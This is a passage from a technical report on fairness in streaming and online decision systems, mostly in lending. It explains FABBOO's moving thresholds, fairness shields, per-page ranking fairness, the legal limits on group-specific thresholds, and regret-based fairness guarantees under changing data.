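A lender can change its model's decisions before applicants receive them, without retraining the model. A correction then takes effect with the next applicant instead of after the next round of training. But the lender has to know each applicant's group, and it will sometimes give two similar people different decisions because they belong to different groups.

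### How FABBOO moves a threshold

FABBOO weights the training data so that the model learns rare outcomes, and it lowers the approval threshold for a group that has received too few approvals.

The model uses boosting, which combines many simple models into one score. In the main tests, Iosifidis and colleagues used 20 small decision trees. The trees train on each new case one after another, and the weight of the case depends on how well the earlier trees classified it. If $y$ is the true outcome (1 or −1) and $H_i(x)$ is the prediction of tree $i$, then

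$$q_i = q_{i-1} + y\,H_i(x) - \frac{\gamma}{2+\gamma}, \qquad w_{i+1} = \min\bigl\{(1-\gamma)^{q_i/2},\,1\bigr\}$$

Here $q_0=0$ and $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.1$, when the eleventh tree trains, a borrower has a weight of 0.61 if the first ten trees all classified them correctly and keeps the full weight of 1 if they were all wrong.

FABBOO then adjusts this weight for class imbalance. Let $W^+$ and $W^-$ be the shares of favourable and unfavourable outcomes among recent cases. FABBOO divides the weight of a favourable case by $1+W^+-W^-$ and the weight of an unfavourable case by $1-W^++W^-$. If 25% of outcomes are favourable, each favourable case counts double and each unfavourable case counts two thirds as much. Both outcomes then have the same total weight, because 0.25 × 2 = 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5.

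Older cases count less toward the shares, as they do in a decayed gap. The main tests used a decay factor of 0.9, so a case loses half its influence after about seven more cases. In simulated streams, lower factors made the weights fluctuate, while factors close to 1 made them react too slowly when the rare outcome became the common one. Iosifidis and colleagues recommend values between 0.5 and 0.9.

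The approval threshold starts at a score of 0.5 for everyone. After each case, FABBOO computes the cumulative gap. If the gap exceeds a tolerance, which was 0.0001 in the tests, FABBOO calculates the disadvantaged group's shortfall in approvals, as described earlier. Suppose the lender has approved 450 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B. The shortfall is

$$1000\cdot\frac{450}{1000}-300=150$$

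FABBOO then searches a window of up to 2,000 earlier applicants from group B whose true outcome was favourable. It takes those the model rejected, ranks them by score and makes the 150th-highest score the new threshold for group B. If that score is 0.41, applicants from group B now need 0.41, while those from group A still need 0.5. When the shortfall has shrunk to ten, FABBOO uses the tenth-highest score, perhaps 0.49, so the threshold returns towards 0.5 as the gap closes.

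The 150 people on the list don't get loans. The lower threshold benefits later applicants, and each one from group B also adds to the group's total applications. If group A's approval rate stayed at 45%, the lender would therefore have to approve 273 of them in a row to reach parity, because (300 + 273)/(1,000 + 273) = 0.45. The formula underestimates the number of approvals needed, but FABBOO recalculates the shortfall after every case, so the error does not accumulate.

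One advantage of FABBOO is that it closes the gap by approving more people in group B, whereas the FAHT tree shrank the gap on the Adult census records mostly by making fewer favourable predictions for men.

However, a lender could not use the method as published. The ranked list consists of creditworthy people whom the model rejected, and a lender never learns which rejected applicants were creditworthy, so its list would always be empty. For demographic parity, the lender could instead rank everyone it rejected in group B, but Iosifidis and colleagues did not test this.

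### What FABBOO achieved

Iosifidis and colleagues compared methods on nine data sets by their cumulative gaps, which FABBOO is built to minimize. The table shows the demographic parity gap on four of the data sets, with balanced accuracy in brackets.

| | Adult | KDD census | COMPAS | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABBOO | 0.0018 (76.3%) | 0.0001 (79.0%) | 0.0180 (64.3%) | 0.0317 (66.9%) |
| FABBOO, correcting within blocks of 1,000 | 0.1697 (61.6%) | 0.0334 (75.7%) | 0.0084 (55.6%) | −0.0644 (68.2%) |
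| Plain boosting | 0.1783 (73.9%) | 0.0377 (64.8%) | 0.2730 (65.2%) | 0.0556 (68.7%) |
| FAHT | 0.1675 (73.1%) | 0.0300 (63.3%) | 0.2320 (64.3%) | −0.0034 (65.6%) |

The moving threshold produced nearly all of the fairness. Without the class weights, FABBOO had a gap of 0.0019 on Adult, practically the same as the full version. Over all nine data sets, the version without weights kept the average gap just under 0.01, but its balanced accuracy averaged only 64%, compared with 71% for full FABBOO. The class weights therefore mainly improved balanced accuracy.

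On COMPAS, the version that corrects within blocks had a smaller gap than FABBOO, though its predictions were not much better than guessing. The Loan result is more relevant here because the dataset contains real loans in their original order. On Loan, FABBOO reduced the gap only from 5.6 to 3.2 percentage points and lost nearly 2 points of balanced accuracy compared with plain boosting. FAHT almost eliminated the gap but was about 1 point less accurate than FABBOO.

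When Iosifidis and colleagues set FABBOO to reduce the equal opportunity gap instead, the gap on Adult was 0.0115, compared with 0.1906 for plain boosting. They also tested different sizes for the window of past applicants on simulated drift. After a sudden change, a window of 500 cases soon contained only new cases and gave a small gap. Windows of 1,000 or more still held cases from before the change, so the threshold suited current applicants less well.

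The study lists reoffending, a felony and a default on a payment as the "positive" outcomes for three of the data sets. If the list is right, FABBOO closed gaps in these data by predicting more crimes or defaults for the protected group, which hardly benefits its members. The list may contain mistakes, though, because it also gives incomes below $50,000 as the positive outcome for the Adult data set, while the class sizes reported next to it fit incomes above that level. Either way, a developer who uses the method should check which outcome people want.

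### Finding the cheapest override

A lender can easily keep the gap in approval rates between groups small if it ignores the model's advice. *Algorithmic Fairness*, by Cano and colleagues, describes a rule that approves the next applicant if the approval rate so far is at or below a target, and rejects them otherwise. After $t$ decisions, the rate is always within $1/t$ of the target. A lender that applied this rule to each group would have almost no gap after a few hundred decisions.

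Overriding as few decisions as possible is harder. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for a period with a known number of decisions. A fairness shield is a separate component that receives each applicant's group, the model's recommendation and the cost of changing that recommendation, and then makes the final decision. The shield guarantees that the gap at the end of the period will not exceed a limit $\kappa$, whoever applies, and does so at the lowest expected cost.

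The calculation starts at the end of the period. A complete history $\tau$ has a value of zero if its gap is within the limit and infinity if it is not. The value of a shorter history is the expected cost from that point on:

$$v(\tau)=\sum_{x}\theta(x)\,\min\bigl\{v(\tau,\text{follow}),\; v(\tau,\text{override})+c\bigr\}$$

Here $x$ is a possible next applicant together with the model's recommendation, $\theta(x)$ is the probability of $x$, and $c$ is the cost of an override. The calculation works back from the last decision to the first, and the shield then picks the lower-cost option at each decision.

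Suppose a period has four applications, the limit on the gap is 0.5, and each override carries a penalty of 1. Each applicant is equally likely to come from either group, and the model is equally likely to recommend approval or rejection. The lender has approved one applicant from each group. The third applicant is from group B, and the model recommends rejection. The table shows the final gap for each possible fourth applicant if the lender follows the fourth recommendation.

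| Fourth applicant and recommendation | Gap if the third is rejected | Gap if the third is approved |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, approve | 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/2 − 2/2 = 0 |
| Group A, reject | 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 | 1/2 − 2/2 = −0.50 |
| Group B, approve | 1/1 − 2/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 − 3/3 = 0 |
| Group B, reject | 1/1 − 1/3 = 0.67 | 1/1 − 2/3 = 0.33 |

If the shield lets the rejection stand, there is a one in four chance that it will have to override the last decision, so the expected number of overrides is 0.25. Overriding the rejection now would make any later override unnecessary, but the number of overrides would then be 1. Letting the rejection stand therefore requires fewer overrides on average.

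Suppose the lender has approved the first applicant, from group A, and rejected the second, from group B. The third is from group A, and the model recommends approval. If the lender approves this person and the last applicant is also from group A, the final gap will be either 0.67 or 1, and both exceed the limit. Approval therefore has an infinite cost. Rejection has a cost of 1 now and an expected cost of 0.25 later, so the shield overrides the model and rejects the applicant. The same person would have got the loan if the lender had also approved the second applicant.

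Calculating directly over all histories would be impossible for longer periods. With two groups and two possible decisions, 100 applications have about $10^{60}$ possible histories. But the demographic parity gap depends only on the numbers of applicants and approvals in each group, and these four counts have only about 4.6 million possible combinations. Cano and colleagues computed a shield for 100 decisions in about one second.

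The limit holds in every possible history, even if the lender has misjudged how often each group applies. Wrong probabilities only make the overrides more expensive than necessary. A shield that satisfies the limit always exists, because approving everyone or rejecting everyone leaves no gap between the groups. A weakness of the guarantee is that it can force the shield close to one of these extremes. If the first 99 applicants are all from group A and the last is from group B, group B's approval rate will be 0% or 100%. With a limit of 10 percentage points, the shield must therefore have approved at least 90% or at most 10% of the first 99.

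### What overrides cost in the tests

Cano and colleagues tested shields on models trained with five methods, four of them designed to reduce unfairness. They used four data sets and limits from 5 to 20 percentage points. Without a shield, the demographic parity gap exceeded its limit in 44% of the simulated periods, and the equal opportunity gap exceeded its limit in 65%. With a shield, neither gap exceeded its limit in any period.

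Some of these violations must have been due to chance. If a lender tossed a fair coin to decide on 50 applicants from each group in every period, the gap between their approval rates would exceed 10 percentage points in about 27% of periods and 5 points in about 62%. A shield overrides decisions to remove these gaps too. Cano and colleagues want this because they require each period to be fair, not only the average over many periods. But an applicant can then be denied a loan to offset a gap that arose by chance.

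When shields for demographic parity had to keep the gap between groups' approval rates within 10 points, they reduced accuracy by less than 4% on most data, but by 6.5% to 8.7% on a set of bank marketing records. The smaller age group in these records contains 2.6% of customers, or an average of fewer than three in each period of 100. If three appear, their approval rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and the shield has to bring the rate for everyone else within 10 points of one of these values. This restriction probably explains much of the loss.

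Fairness training and shields worked well together. On the Adult dataset, with women and men as the groups, a shield reduced an ordinary model's accuracy by 1.9%. It reduced the accuracy of a model trained to have a small gap between the groups by only 0.4%, because fewer decisions needed changing.

Enforcing equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more, by 8% to 12% on Adult and by more than half on the German credit records. The shield has to act before the applicant's creditworthiness is known, so it must allow for both possibilities. On the German records, a lender would do hardly any worse by rejecting everyone, since it would still be right about the 30% who were bad risks, though Cano and colleagues describe the loss from shields as small in most cases. These shields also need each true outcome soon after the decision, and a lender doesn't have it that soon.

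Every override carried the same penalty in these tests, so the shields changed clear decisions as readily as borderline ones. FABBOO, by comparison, approves the people just below the usual threshold. Cano and colleagues suggest increasing the penalty for an override when the model is more confident, but they left this for later work.

### When one period follows another

If a lender continues past 100 decisions and uses the same shield again in every period, each period will be within the limit, but the total may not be. The reason is the paradox described earlier, in which most of one group applies when approvals are scarce. Cano and colleagues prove that the total stays within the limit if every period has equal numbers of applicants from the two groups, but this condition will almost never be met.

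They propose two other methods. The first keeps each group's approval rate within a fixed band, such as 40% to 50%, in every period. Each group's overall rate is an average of these rates, so it also stays within the band, and the total gap between groups cannot exceed 10 points. But if a group has only two applicants in a period, its rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a band may contain none of these. For a band 10 points wide, the method requires at least ten applicants from each group per period. If a group has fewer, the shield leaves all of the model's decisions unchanged.

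The second method computes a new shield at the start of each period, using the full history so far. Its guarantee depends on having enough people from both groups in the total, which becomes easier as the record grows. Cano and colleagues tested all three methods over ten periods of 50 decisions:

| | Demographic parity: conditions met | Demographic parity: within limit | Equal opportunity: conditions met | Equal opportunity: within limit |
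|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shield every period | 0% | 95.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed band | 43.8% | 83.1% | 4.1% | 56.4% |
| New shield every period | 100% | 100% | 49.8% | 100% |

The band did worst because its shield was so often inactive, even though it seems the safest in theory. The shield also reduced accuracy substantially when it was active. On the Adult dataset, the reduction was 11.9% for demographic parity, compared with 1.4% for the new shields.

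The new shields are the best of the three, but they have the weaknesses of any measure based on a cumulative gap. Suppose a lender has approved half of 5,000 applicants in each group. In the next period, with 25 applicants from each group, it could approve everyone in group A and no one in group B. The cumulative gap in approval rates would be half a percentage point, so a shield with a 10-point limit would not override any of these decisions.

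### Changing the order instead of the answer

A news or video platform decides whose work appears first, rather than whom to approve or reject. Ghosh, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continuous Fairness On Data Streams* that a list can represent creators from every ethnic group fairly overall and still put most of one group on later pages, which few users open. They therefore require every page to represent the groups fairly.

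If group $g$ should have a share $f(g)$ and a page has $s$ items, the page must contain $f(g)\cdot s$ items from that group, rounded either down or up. With five items per page and target shares of 50%, 20% and 30% for groups C, A and H, each page needs two or three items from C, one from A and one or two from H.

Rounding makes this rule looser than it seems. A group with a target of 30% can get one item on every five-item page, which keeps its share at 20% indefinitely. On 25-item pages, its share must be between 28% and 32%.

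The system counts each group's items on a page by subtracting the group's running total at the end of the previous page from its total at the end of the current one. This takes a fraction of a millisecond. If a page breaks the rule, the system rearranges the items in the current window. If the window has too few items from some group, the system waits for a set number of further items and rearranges them together with those in the window.

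In an example by Ghosh and colleagues, a window has three pages of five items. Together, the pages need at least six items from group C, but the window has only five. The system reads five more items and now has six from C, seven from A and seven from H. It arranges three pages in the order A, H, C, C, H, which uses all six items from C. The remaining five items follow, with one from A and one from H restarting the pattern and three from A at the end.

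The repetition matters because the window moves forward one item at a time, so any five consecutive items may become a page. Any five consecutive items from a repeated five-item pattern contain the same mix. Of the 16 ways to choose five consecutive items from these 20, 7 satisfied the rule in the original order and 13 do in the new order. The last three fail because of the leftover items from group A.

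The pattern also gives each group the same positions every time. If each page shows one repetition of the pattern, the first creator is always from group A. The rule covers only the mix of groups on a page, so this does not violate it.

Ghosh and colleagues measured the share of possible pages that satisfied the rule before and after rearrangement:

| Data and grouping | Items per page | Extra items | Before | After |
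|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients, five age bands, window of 1,000 | 25 | 100 | 8% | 95% |
| Tweets, five kinds of sentiment | 25 | 500 | 0% | 32% |
| Tweets, five kinds of sentiment | 250 | 500 | 0% | 96% |
| Film ratings, two moods | 250 | 500 | 2% | 98% |
| Film ratings, five rating levels | 250 | 500 | 0% | 21% |

More groups and smaller pages made the task harder. These results show that the algorithm can rearrange categories quickly, but they provide little evidence about fairness to people. Only the hospital data used a personal attribute, and rearranging patients by age would be more harmful than rearranging videos on a platform.

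Ghosh and colleagues also asked ten graduate students whether they preferred lists balanced on every page or lists balanced only overall. About 89% preferred balance on every page, which matches eight out of nine people, so one answer may be missing. More importantly, the lists mixed music genres and video types, so the students probably preferred the variety and weren't judging how the platform treats creators.

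### Is it fair to use a different threshold for each group?

The main objection to these corrections is that they treat people differently because of their group. With FABBOO's thresholds of 0.41 and 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.45 gets a loan if they are in group B but is rejected if they are in group A. In one test mentioned earlier, nearly a third of FABBOO's predictions on Adult depended on the person's recorded sex.

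The decision also depends on when someone applies. Once the gap has closed and group B's threshold is back at 0.49, the lender rejects an applicant from group B with a score of 0.45 as well. Under a shield, an applicant's chances can depend on whom the lender approved just before. Timing affects many decisions, but a lender that has run out of money, for example, rejects everyone regardless of their group.

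Supporters can reply that equal scores may not mean equal risks. If the model was trained on few people from group B, it may underestimate how often they repay, and applicants from group B who score 0.41 may repay as often as applicants from group A who score 0.5. A lower threshold for group B then corrects the model's error. The lender can check this by comparing repayment among borrowers just above each group's threshold. If those from group B repay less often, this defence fails.

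The Adult results support the reply for only one kind of gap. Iosifidis and colleagues report kappa, which measures how much predictions agree with true outcomes beyond chance. Without class weights, moving the threshold to equalize opportunity, which concerns approvals among creditworthy people, left kappa about the same (53.7, compared with 52.8 for plain boosting). Moving it to equalize overall approval rates lowered kappa from 52.9 to 48.2, because this required more wrong predictions.

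Another reply is that a method that never uses group membership directly may still favour a group through other features, but less accurately. To raise group B's approval rate, such a model might favour applicants from certain postcodes, which would help some people in group A and miss people in group B who live elsewhere. In their study of pretrial detention, Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that a court under a parity target makes the best decisions by using a separate risk threshold for each group. This is a good argument for separate thresholds, provided the target is justified on other grounds.

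A lender could also intervene less. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano and colleagues suggest overriding decisions only with a small probability, or only when the chance of meeting the target falls too low. A shield could also correct a recommendation before a human expert makes the decision. These changes would reduce the number of people affected, but group membership would still determine some outcomes.

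US law is mostly against separate thresholds. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to "use different cutoff scores" on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. FABBOO does almost exactly this, at least if a court counts the model's score as a test. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids treating applicants less favourably because of characteristics such as race or sex. Its regulations generally don't let lenders ask about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages, so many lenders lack the information that a shield needs. The Act does allow special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, though the federal regulator proposed narrowing this exception in November 2025.

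US courts also distinguish between designing a fair process and changing its results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had unlawfully discriminated by discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The city did not have strong evidence that using the results would have broken the law. The Court did not object to employers considering, before an exam, how to make it fair to all groups. Reducing a gap while designing a model is therefore easier to defend than overriding decisions once their effect on each group is known.

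The European Union allows somewhat more. Its Court of Justice has accepted preferences for women in public employment only when the candidates are equally or almost equally qualified and the employer considers each candidate's individual circumstances. The court rejected automatic priority for women in *Kalanke* (1995) and a preference for less qualified candidates in *Abrahamsson* (2000). A shield that automatically overrides hiring decisions regardless of qualifications would probably violate both conditions.

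A lender that is not allowed to use separate thresholds can lower the threshold for everyone. In the example with 1,000 applicants from each group, a common threshold of 0.41 might add 150 approvals in group B and 120 in group A. Group B would gain as much as under FABBOO, but the gap would shrink only from 15 points to 12, and the lender would take on extra risk in both groups.

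## What can be guaranteed when the data may change in any way?

A fairness shield can keep a gap between groups within its limit no matter who applies, but sometimes only by approving or rejecting nearly everyone. Lenders also want accurate decisions, and online learning theory studies whether they can have both fairness and accuracy when nobody knows how the applicants will change.

### Regret and expert advice

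In the standard setting, called prediction with expert advice, the lender has several fixed rules, or "experts". For each applicant, it chooses the probability of following each rule. It then learns the true outcome, even for people it rejected, and sees which rules were right. Researchers assume an adversary who knows the lender's algorithm and picks the outcomes that hurt the lender most. A guarantee against this adversary covers every possible sequence of outcomes, including those caused by recessions and plant closures.

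Nobody can avoid mistakes against such an adversary. The theory therefore uses regret, which earlier measured the cost of staying consistent with past decisions. Here it compares the lender's mistakes with those of the best single rule in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t-\min_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(f)$$

Let $\ell_t$ be the probability that the lender's decision on applicant $t$ is wrong, and let $\ell_t(f)$ be that probability for rule $f$. An algorithm has "no regret" if the difference between its total, $\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t$, and the best rule's total, $\min_f \sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(f)$, grows more slowly than $T$. Its error rate then ends up close to the best rule's or below it.

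The classic no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights. Every rule starts with a weight of 1, each mistake multiplies its weight by $1-\eta$, and the lender follows each rule with a probability proportional to its weight. With two rules and $\eta=0.1$, if one rule has made ten more mistakes than the other, the lender follows the worse rule 26% of the time. With $d$ rules and a suitable $\eta$, regret grows at most like $\sqrt{T\log d}$. For ten rules and 10,000 applicants, that is about 150 extra mistakes, or 1.5 percentage points of error, ignoring constant factors.

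### Fair rules can combine into unfair decisions

*On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2018) added fairness to this setting. Blum and colleagues assume that every rule is fair by itself, with equal error rates for both groups on any sequence. In an unchanging population, the lender could then find the best rule, keep using it and also be fair. They prove that this can fail for equal opportunity, and therefore for equalized odds, when the outcomes change.

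The proof uses two rules: one rejects every applicant, and the other is a model that is wrong slightly more than a quarter of the time, whatever the applicant's group or true outcome. Suppose there are 8,000 applicants and the lender does not use group membership.

| | Group A | Group B | Mistakes if the lender rejects everyone | Mistakes if it uses the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1,000 would repay, 1,000 would default | 2,000 would default | 1,000 | Slightly over 1,000 |
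| Second half | 1,000 would repay, 1,000 would default | 2,000 would repay | 3,000 | Slightly over 1,000 |

In the first half, rejecting everyone is slightly better. A lender that often used the model would do worse than one that rejected everyone, and if everyone defaulted from then on, it would never make up the difference. A no-regret lender must therefore reject nearly everyone in the first half and switch to the model soon after the second half begins.

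By the end, it has rejected all 1,000 creditworthy people in group A from the first half and about 250 from the second, or 62.5% of the group's 2,000. In group B, all the creditworthy people applied in the second half, so it has rejected only about 25% of them. The equal opportunity gap is 37.5 percentage points, although both rules are fair and each group has equal numbers of repayers and defaulters. Using the model throughout would have been fair and made about as many mistakes in total, but the lender could not have known this in the first half.

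If the lender could use group membership, it could avoid this outcome by using the model for group A from the start. Blum and colleagues therefore construct a second sequence for lenders that use group membership. In this sequence, the two rules are to approve everyone and to reject everyone, and an applicant in group A is creditworthy only when the lender is about 99% certain to reject them. If group A makes up 10% of applicants, any no-regret lender ends up with a gap of about 43 points or more.

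This second result is less worrying in practice. At most about 1% of group A's applicants in the sequence are creditworthy, and the adversary has to react to the lender's exact probabilities. The guaranteed gap also shrinks to about 1 point as group A approaches 49% of applicants. Blum and colleagues do not settle whether a lender that uses group membership can succeed when the groups are balanced.

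### Equal error rates are possible, at a price

Blum and colleagues also have a positive result for a weaker kind of fairness. Equalized error rates require only that the lender be wrong equally often about each group, counting wrong approvals and wrong rejections together. If every rule meets this condition, the lender can meet it too by running multiplicative weights separately for each group. This works because the algorithm does almost exactly as well as the best rule in each group, and the best rule is equally accurate in both.

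Their proof guarantees a gap of at most $\alpha$ once each group has about $36\ln(d)/\alpha^2$ applicants. With two rules ($d = 2$), that is about 10,000 applicants per group for a 5-point gap and 250,000 for a 1-point gap.

Sharing one set of weights between the groups can produce very unequal error rates. Suppose 4,000 people apply in blocks of 1,000, alternating between group A and group B, starting with A. Only rule 1 is right about the first and last blocks, and only rule 2 is right about the two in between, so each rule is wrong about half of each group. With $\eta=0.1$, however, the lender is wrong about fewer than 1% of group A and more than 99% of group B, because each block from group B arrives just after the lender has learned to trust the wrong rule.

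Separate algorithms can also fail if they adapt too quickly. Suppose group A's outcomes always go against the rule the lender currently favours, while in group B one rule is wrong for a long stretch and then the other is. An algorithm that can track the switch will be wrong about at least half of group A but almost nobody in group B. Multiplicative weights would be wrong about roughly half of each group. This makes it fairer on this measure, but only because it makes more mistakes in group B, without helping group A.

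Equal error rates can also hide plain discrimination. In the table of 200 decisions at the start of this report, a lender that approved all of group A and rejected all of group B would be wrong about 40 people in each group. Blum and colleagues give a similar example about college admissions and do not claim that equal error rates suit every task.

### Steering an average into a target

*A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability* (Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz, 2021) gives a general test for whether an accuracy goal and a fairness goal are compatible. The test uses David Blackwell's 1956 theory of approachability. Each decision produces a list of numbers, such as its error and its contribution to each group's approval rate. The lender wants the running average of these lists to end up inside a target set $C$, where both goals hold.

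In their setting, the adversary controls only the outcomes. The applicants' features $x$ and groups $s$ come from a fixed distribution $Q$, and the lender learns each applicant's group only after deciding. If $m$ is the list of numbers, $q$ is a way of choosing outcomes and $p$ is a way of deciding, the lender can reach a closed, convex target exactly when

$$\text{for every } q \text{ there is a } p \text{ such that } \int m(p,q,x,s)\,dQ(x,s)\in C$$

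In other words, for every pattern of outcomes, the lender must have a response that would work if it knew the pattern in advance. Since it doesn't know the pattern, after each decision it finds the point of the target closest to its average so far, then chooses its next probabilities to push the average towards that point whatever the outcome. If the lender knows $Q$, the distance between the average and the target shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. If the condition fails, a single unchanging pattern of outcomes can keep the average away from the target forever, so the lender can miss the target even without drift.

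Demographic parity and overall calibration are one compatible pair. The decisions are now forecasts of repayment, and parity means that the average forecast is the same for each group. If half of all applicants repay, the lender can meet both goals by forecasting 50% for everyone. This is not very useful, because if 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay, the forecast is wrong for both groups.

No regret and equal accuracy across groups are one pair of goals that cannot both be guaranteed. Suppose a lender sees only whether applicants own a home, as 70% of group A and 40% of group B do. All homeowners would default, and so would 55% of other applicants. A no-regret lender must reject nearly everybody, so its decisions are correct for 86.5% of group A and 73% of group B. To reduce this gap from 13.5 points to 5, it could approve 28% of the homeowners, all of whom would default. The gap would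 shrink because the lender made more mistakes, and no creditworthy applicant would benefit.

When goals conflict, the same theory gives the best possible compromise. Suppose the lender wants accurate forecasts within each group and equal average forecasts across groups. In the homeownership example, the groups' features differ by 30 points. If outcomes depend on group only through these features, the guaranteed calibration error (added over both groups) and the guaranteed parity gap must sum to at least 30 points. A lender that promises a parity gap of 10 points cannot promise a calibration error below 20. If outcomes can depend on group directly, the sum must be at least 100 points, which makes the guarantee almost worthless.

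Chzhen and colleagues also question whether any useful rule meets the assumption that Blum and colleagues make. A coin toss has the same expected error rate for both groups on every sequence, but an ordinary credit model does not, because the people it approves in group A might all repay while those it approves in group B all default.

### When the lender never learns about the people it rejects

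The results on expert advice assume that the lender learns every outcome. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) deals with selective labels, also called one-sided feedback or "apple tasting", because one has to bite an apple to find out whether it is good. But it assumes that applicants come independently from a fixed, unknown population. This assumption is common. Zhang and Liu tabulate twelve works on settings where decisions do not affect the population, and nine of them make it.

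Bechavod and colleagues require fairness in every round. Their main example is the predictive equality gap, which compares wrongful approvals across groups, but the results also hold for equal opportunity. The gap must be small in the whole population, not just in the lender's records.

The algorithm approves roughly the first $\sqrt T$ applicants. Like any constant decision, this leaves no gap between groups, and it reveals outcomes for people the lender would normally reject. The lender then keeps only the rules, and random mixtures of two rules, that look fair on these data. From then on, it learns which of them is most accurate.

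With high probability, the gap stays below the chosen limit plus a slack of order $T^{-1/4}$ in every round. Regret relative to the best policy that meets the limit without the slack grows like $\sqrt T$. For a million applicants, ignoring constants and logarithms, the slack is about 3 percentage points and the regret is about 1,000 extra mistakes.

With 1,000 candidate rules and a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, the omitted logarithmic factor alone raises the slack to about 12 points and the period in which the lender approves everyone to about 3,700 applicants. If half of them defaulted, the lender would have made about 1,850 bad loans to learn what is fair, and some of those borrowers would be worse off.

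No algorithm could do much better. Bechavod and colleagues construct two populations that are almost indistinguishable and two accurate rules, only one of which is fair. If the permitted gap is $\gamma$, the lender needs about $1/\gamma^2$ applicants to tell the populations apart. Until then, it has to rely heavily on approving or rejecting everyone. The lender needs about 400 applicants for a permitted gap of 5 points and about 10,000 for a gap of 1 point, again ignoring constants.

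### Fairness limits in a changing environment

Another line of work lets the population change between batches of data. It uses meta-learning, which means finding a starting model that a few training steps can adapt to a new batch. Zhao, Chen and Thuraisingham (2021), in *Fairness-Aware Online Meta-learning*, introduced the first version with fairness constraints, FFML. It adjusts the model together with a penalty on unfairness, which rises when the model breaks the limit. For a model $\theta_t$ used on batch $t$, the violation is

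$$g(\theta_t)=|\text{difference between the groups' average scores}|-\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted difference. FFML guarantees that these violations add up to at most about $\sqrt{T\log T}$ over $T$ batches, while regret grows like $\log T$. Zhao and colleagues state openly that individual rounds may break the limit.

Individual batches can break the constraint by a wide margin. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and the difference is zero in 90 batches and 0.50 in the other ten. The total violation is 90 × (−0.05) + 10 × 0.45 = 0, so the run as a whole meets the constraint, although people in ten batches faced a difference ten times the limit.

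Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) addressed part of this problem in *Adaptive Fairness-Aware Online Meta-Learning for Changing Environments* with FairSAOML, which trains several copies of the model on intervals of different lengths, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 batches, and combines them. After a sudden change, copies that have restarted on new data can gain weight in the combination. Over any $\tau$ consecutive batches, regret is at most about $\sqrt{\tau\log T}$ and the total violation is at most about $(\tau T\log T)^{1/4}$.

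*Towards Fair Disentangled Online Learning for Changing Environments* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents FairDolce, which sets negative violations to zero before adding them up, so good batches cannot offset bad ones. Its model separates features that stay meaningful in every environment from those that vary. The total violation is at most about $\sqrt T$, and regret grows at most like $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, where $P_T$ is the total distance the best model moves over time. If the best model moves by a fixed amount in every batch, $P_T$ grows like $T$, so the regret bound also grows like $T$ and no longer guarantees that average regret shrinks.

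The table gives the violation bounds for 96 batches, the number in one of the FairSAOML tests. It leaves out constant factors, which could make the true bounds larger.

| Method and period | Total violation | Average per batch |
|---|---|---|
| FFML, all 96 batches | 20.9 | 0.22 |
| FairSAOML, all 96 batches | 14.3 | 0.15 |
| FairSAOML, any 32 batches | 10.9 | 0.34 |
| FairSAOML, any single batch | 4.6 | 4.6 |
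| FairDolce, all 96 batches | 9.8 | 0.10 |

If scores run from 0 to 1, a violation cannot exceed 1, so the single-batch bound is useless. More data help with long stretches but not short ones. In a run of a million batches, FairSAOML guarantees an average violation below 0.05 only over stretches of at least about 13,000 batches.

FairSAOML did better in tests than these bounds guarantee. The tests used 96 batches of New York police stops from 2009 and 2010, with drift created by moving from one borough to another. In the last several batches, the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions was above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for fairness. However, the tests used neural networks, whereas the proofs assume strongly convex problems, which have a single best solution. The model also trained on some labelled cases from each new batch before the evaluation, and a lender would have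 to wait for those outcomes. The constraint also applies to average scores, and groups with equal average scores can still have very different approval rates, as an earlier example showed.

Later work extends these methods. *Dynamic Environment Responsive Online Meta-Learning with Fairness Awareness* (2024) gives three ways to choose FairSAOML's intervals, all with the same bounds. *Fairness-Aware Active Online Learning with Changing Environment* covers active learning, in which the learner chooses the cases whose outcomes it will obtain.

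### Fair on average or fair at each moment

Only one of these methods guarantees fairness at every moment, and it assumes that the population never changes.

| Result | What may change | When the fairness guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues, separate weights for each group | Outcomes and order of applicants | On average, once each group is large enough |
| Chzhen and colleagues | Outcomes only | On average, in the long run |
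| Bechavod and colleagues | Nothing | In every round, with high probability |
| FFML | The population, between batches | In total over the run; good batches can offset bad ones |
| FairSAOML | The population, between batches | In total over every stretch, but weak for short ones |
| FairDolce | The population, between batches | In total over the run, without offsetting |

No useful guarantee of equal opportunity at every moment is possible if outcomes may change in any way. Suppose the lender approves some people in each group and rejects others. In group A, everyone it approved might repay and everyone it rejected might have defaulted, while in group B the reverse might happen. The lender would then have approved 100% of the creditworthy people in group A and none in group B. To rule this out in advance, it would have to give everyone the same answer or the same chance of approval.

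Demographic parity does not depend on outcomes, so a lender that knows each applicant's group can enforce it in every sufficiently large batch, as a fairness shield does. Enforcing it makes the lender's decisions somewhat less accurate.

Guarantees against an adversary bound regret, which compares the lender with other rules only on the outcomes that occurred. If a loan changes whether someone can repay the next one, a different rule would have led to different outcomes, so a lender with no regret may still have left its applicants worse off than another rule would have.

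## What happens when decisions change the people they judge?

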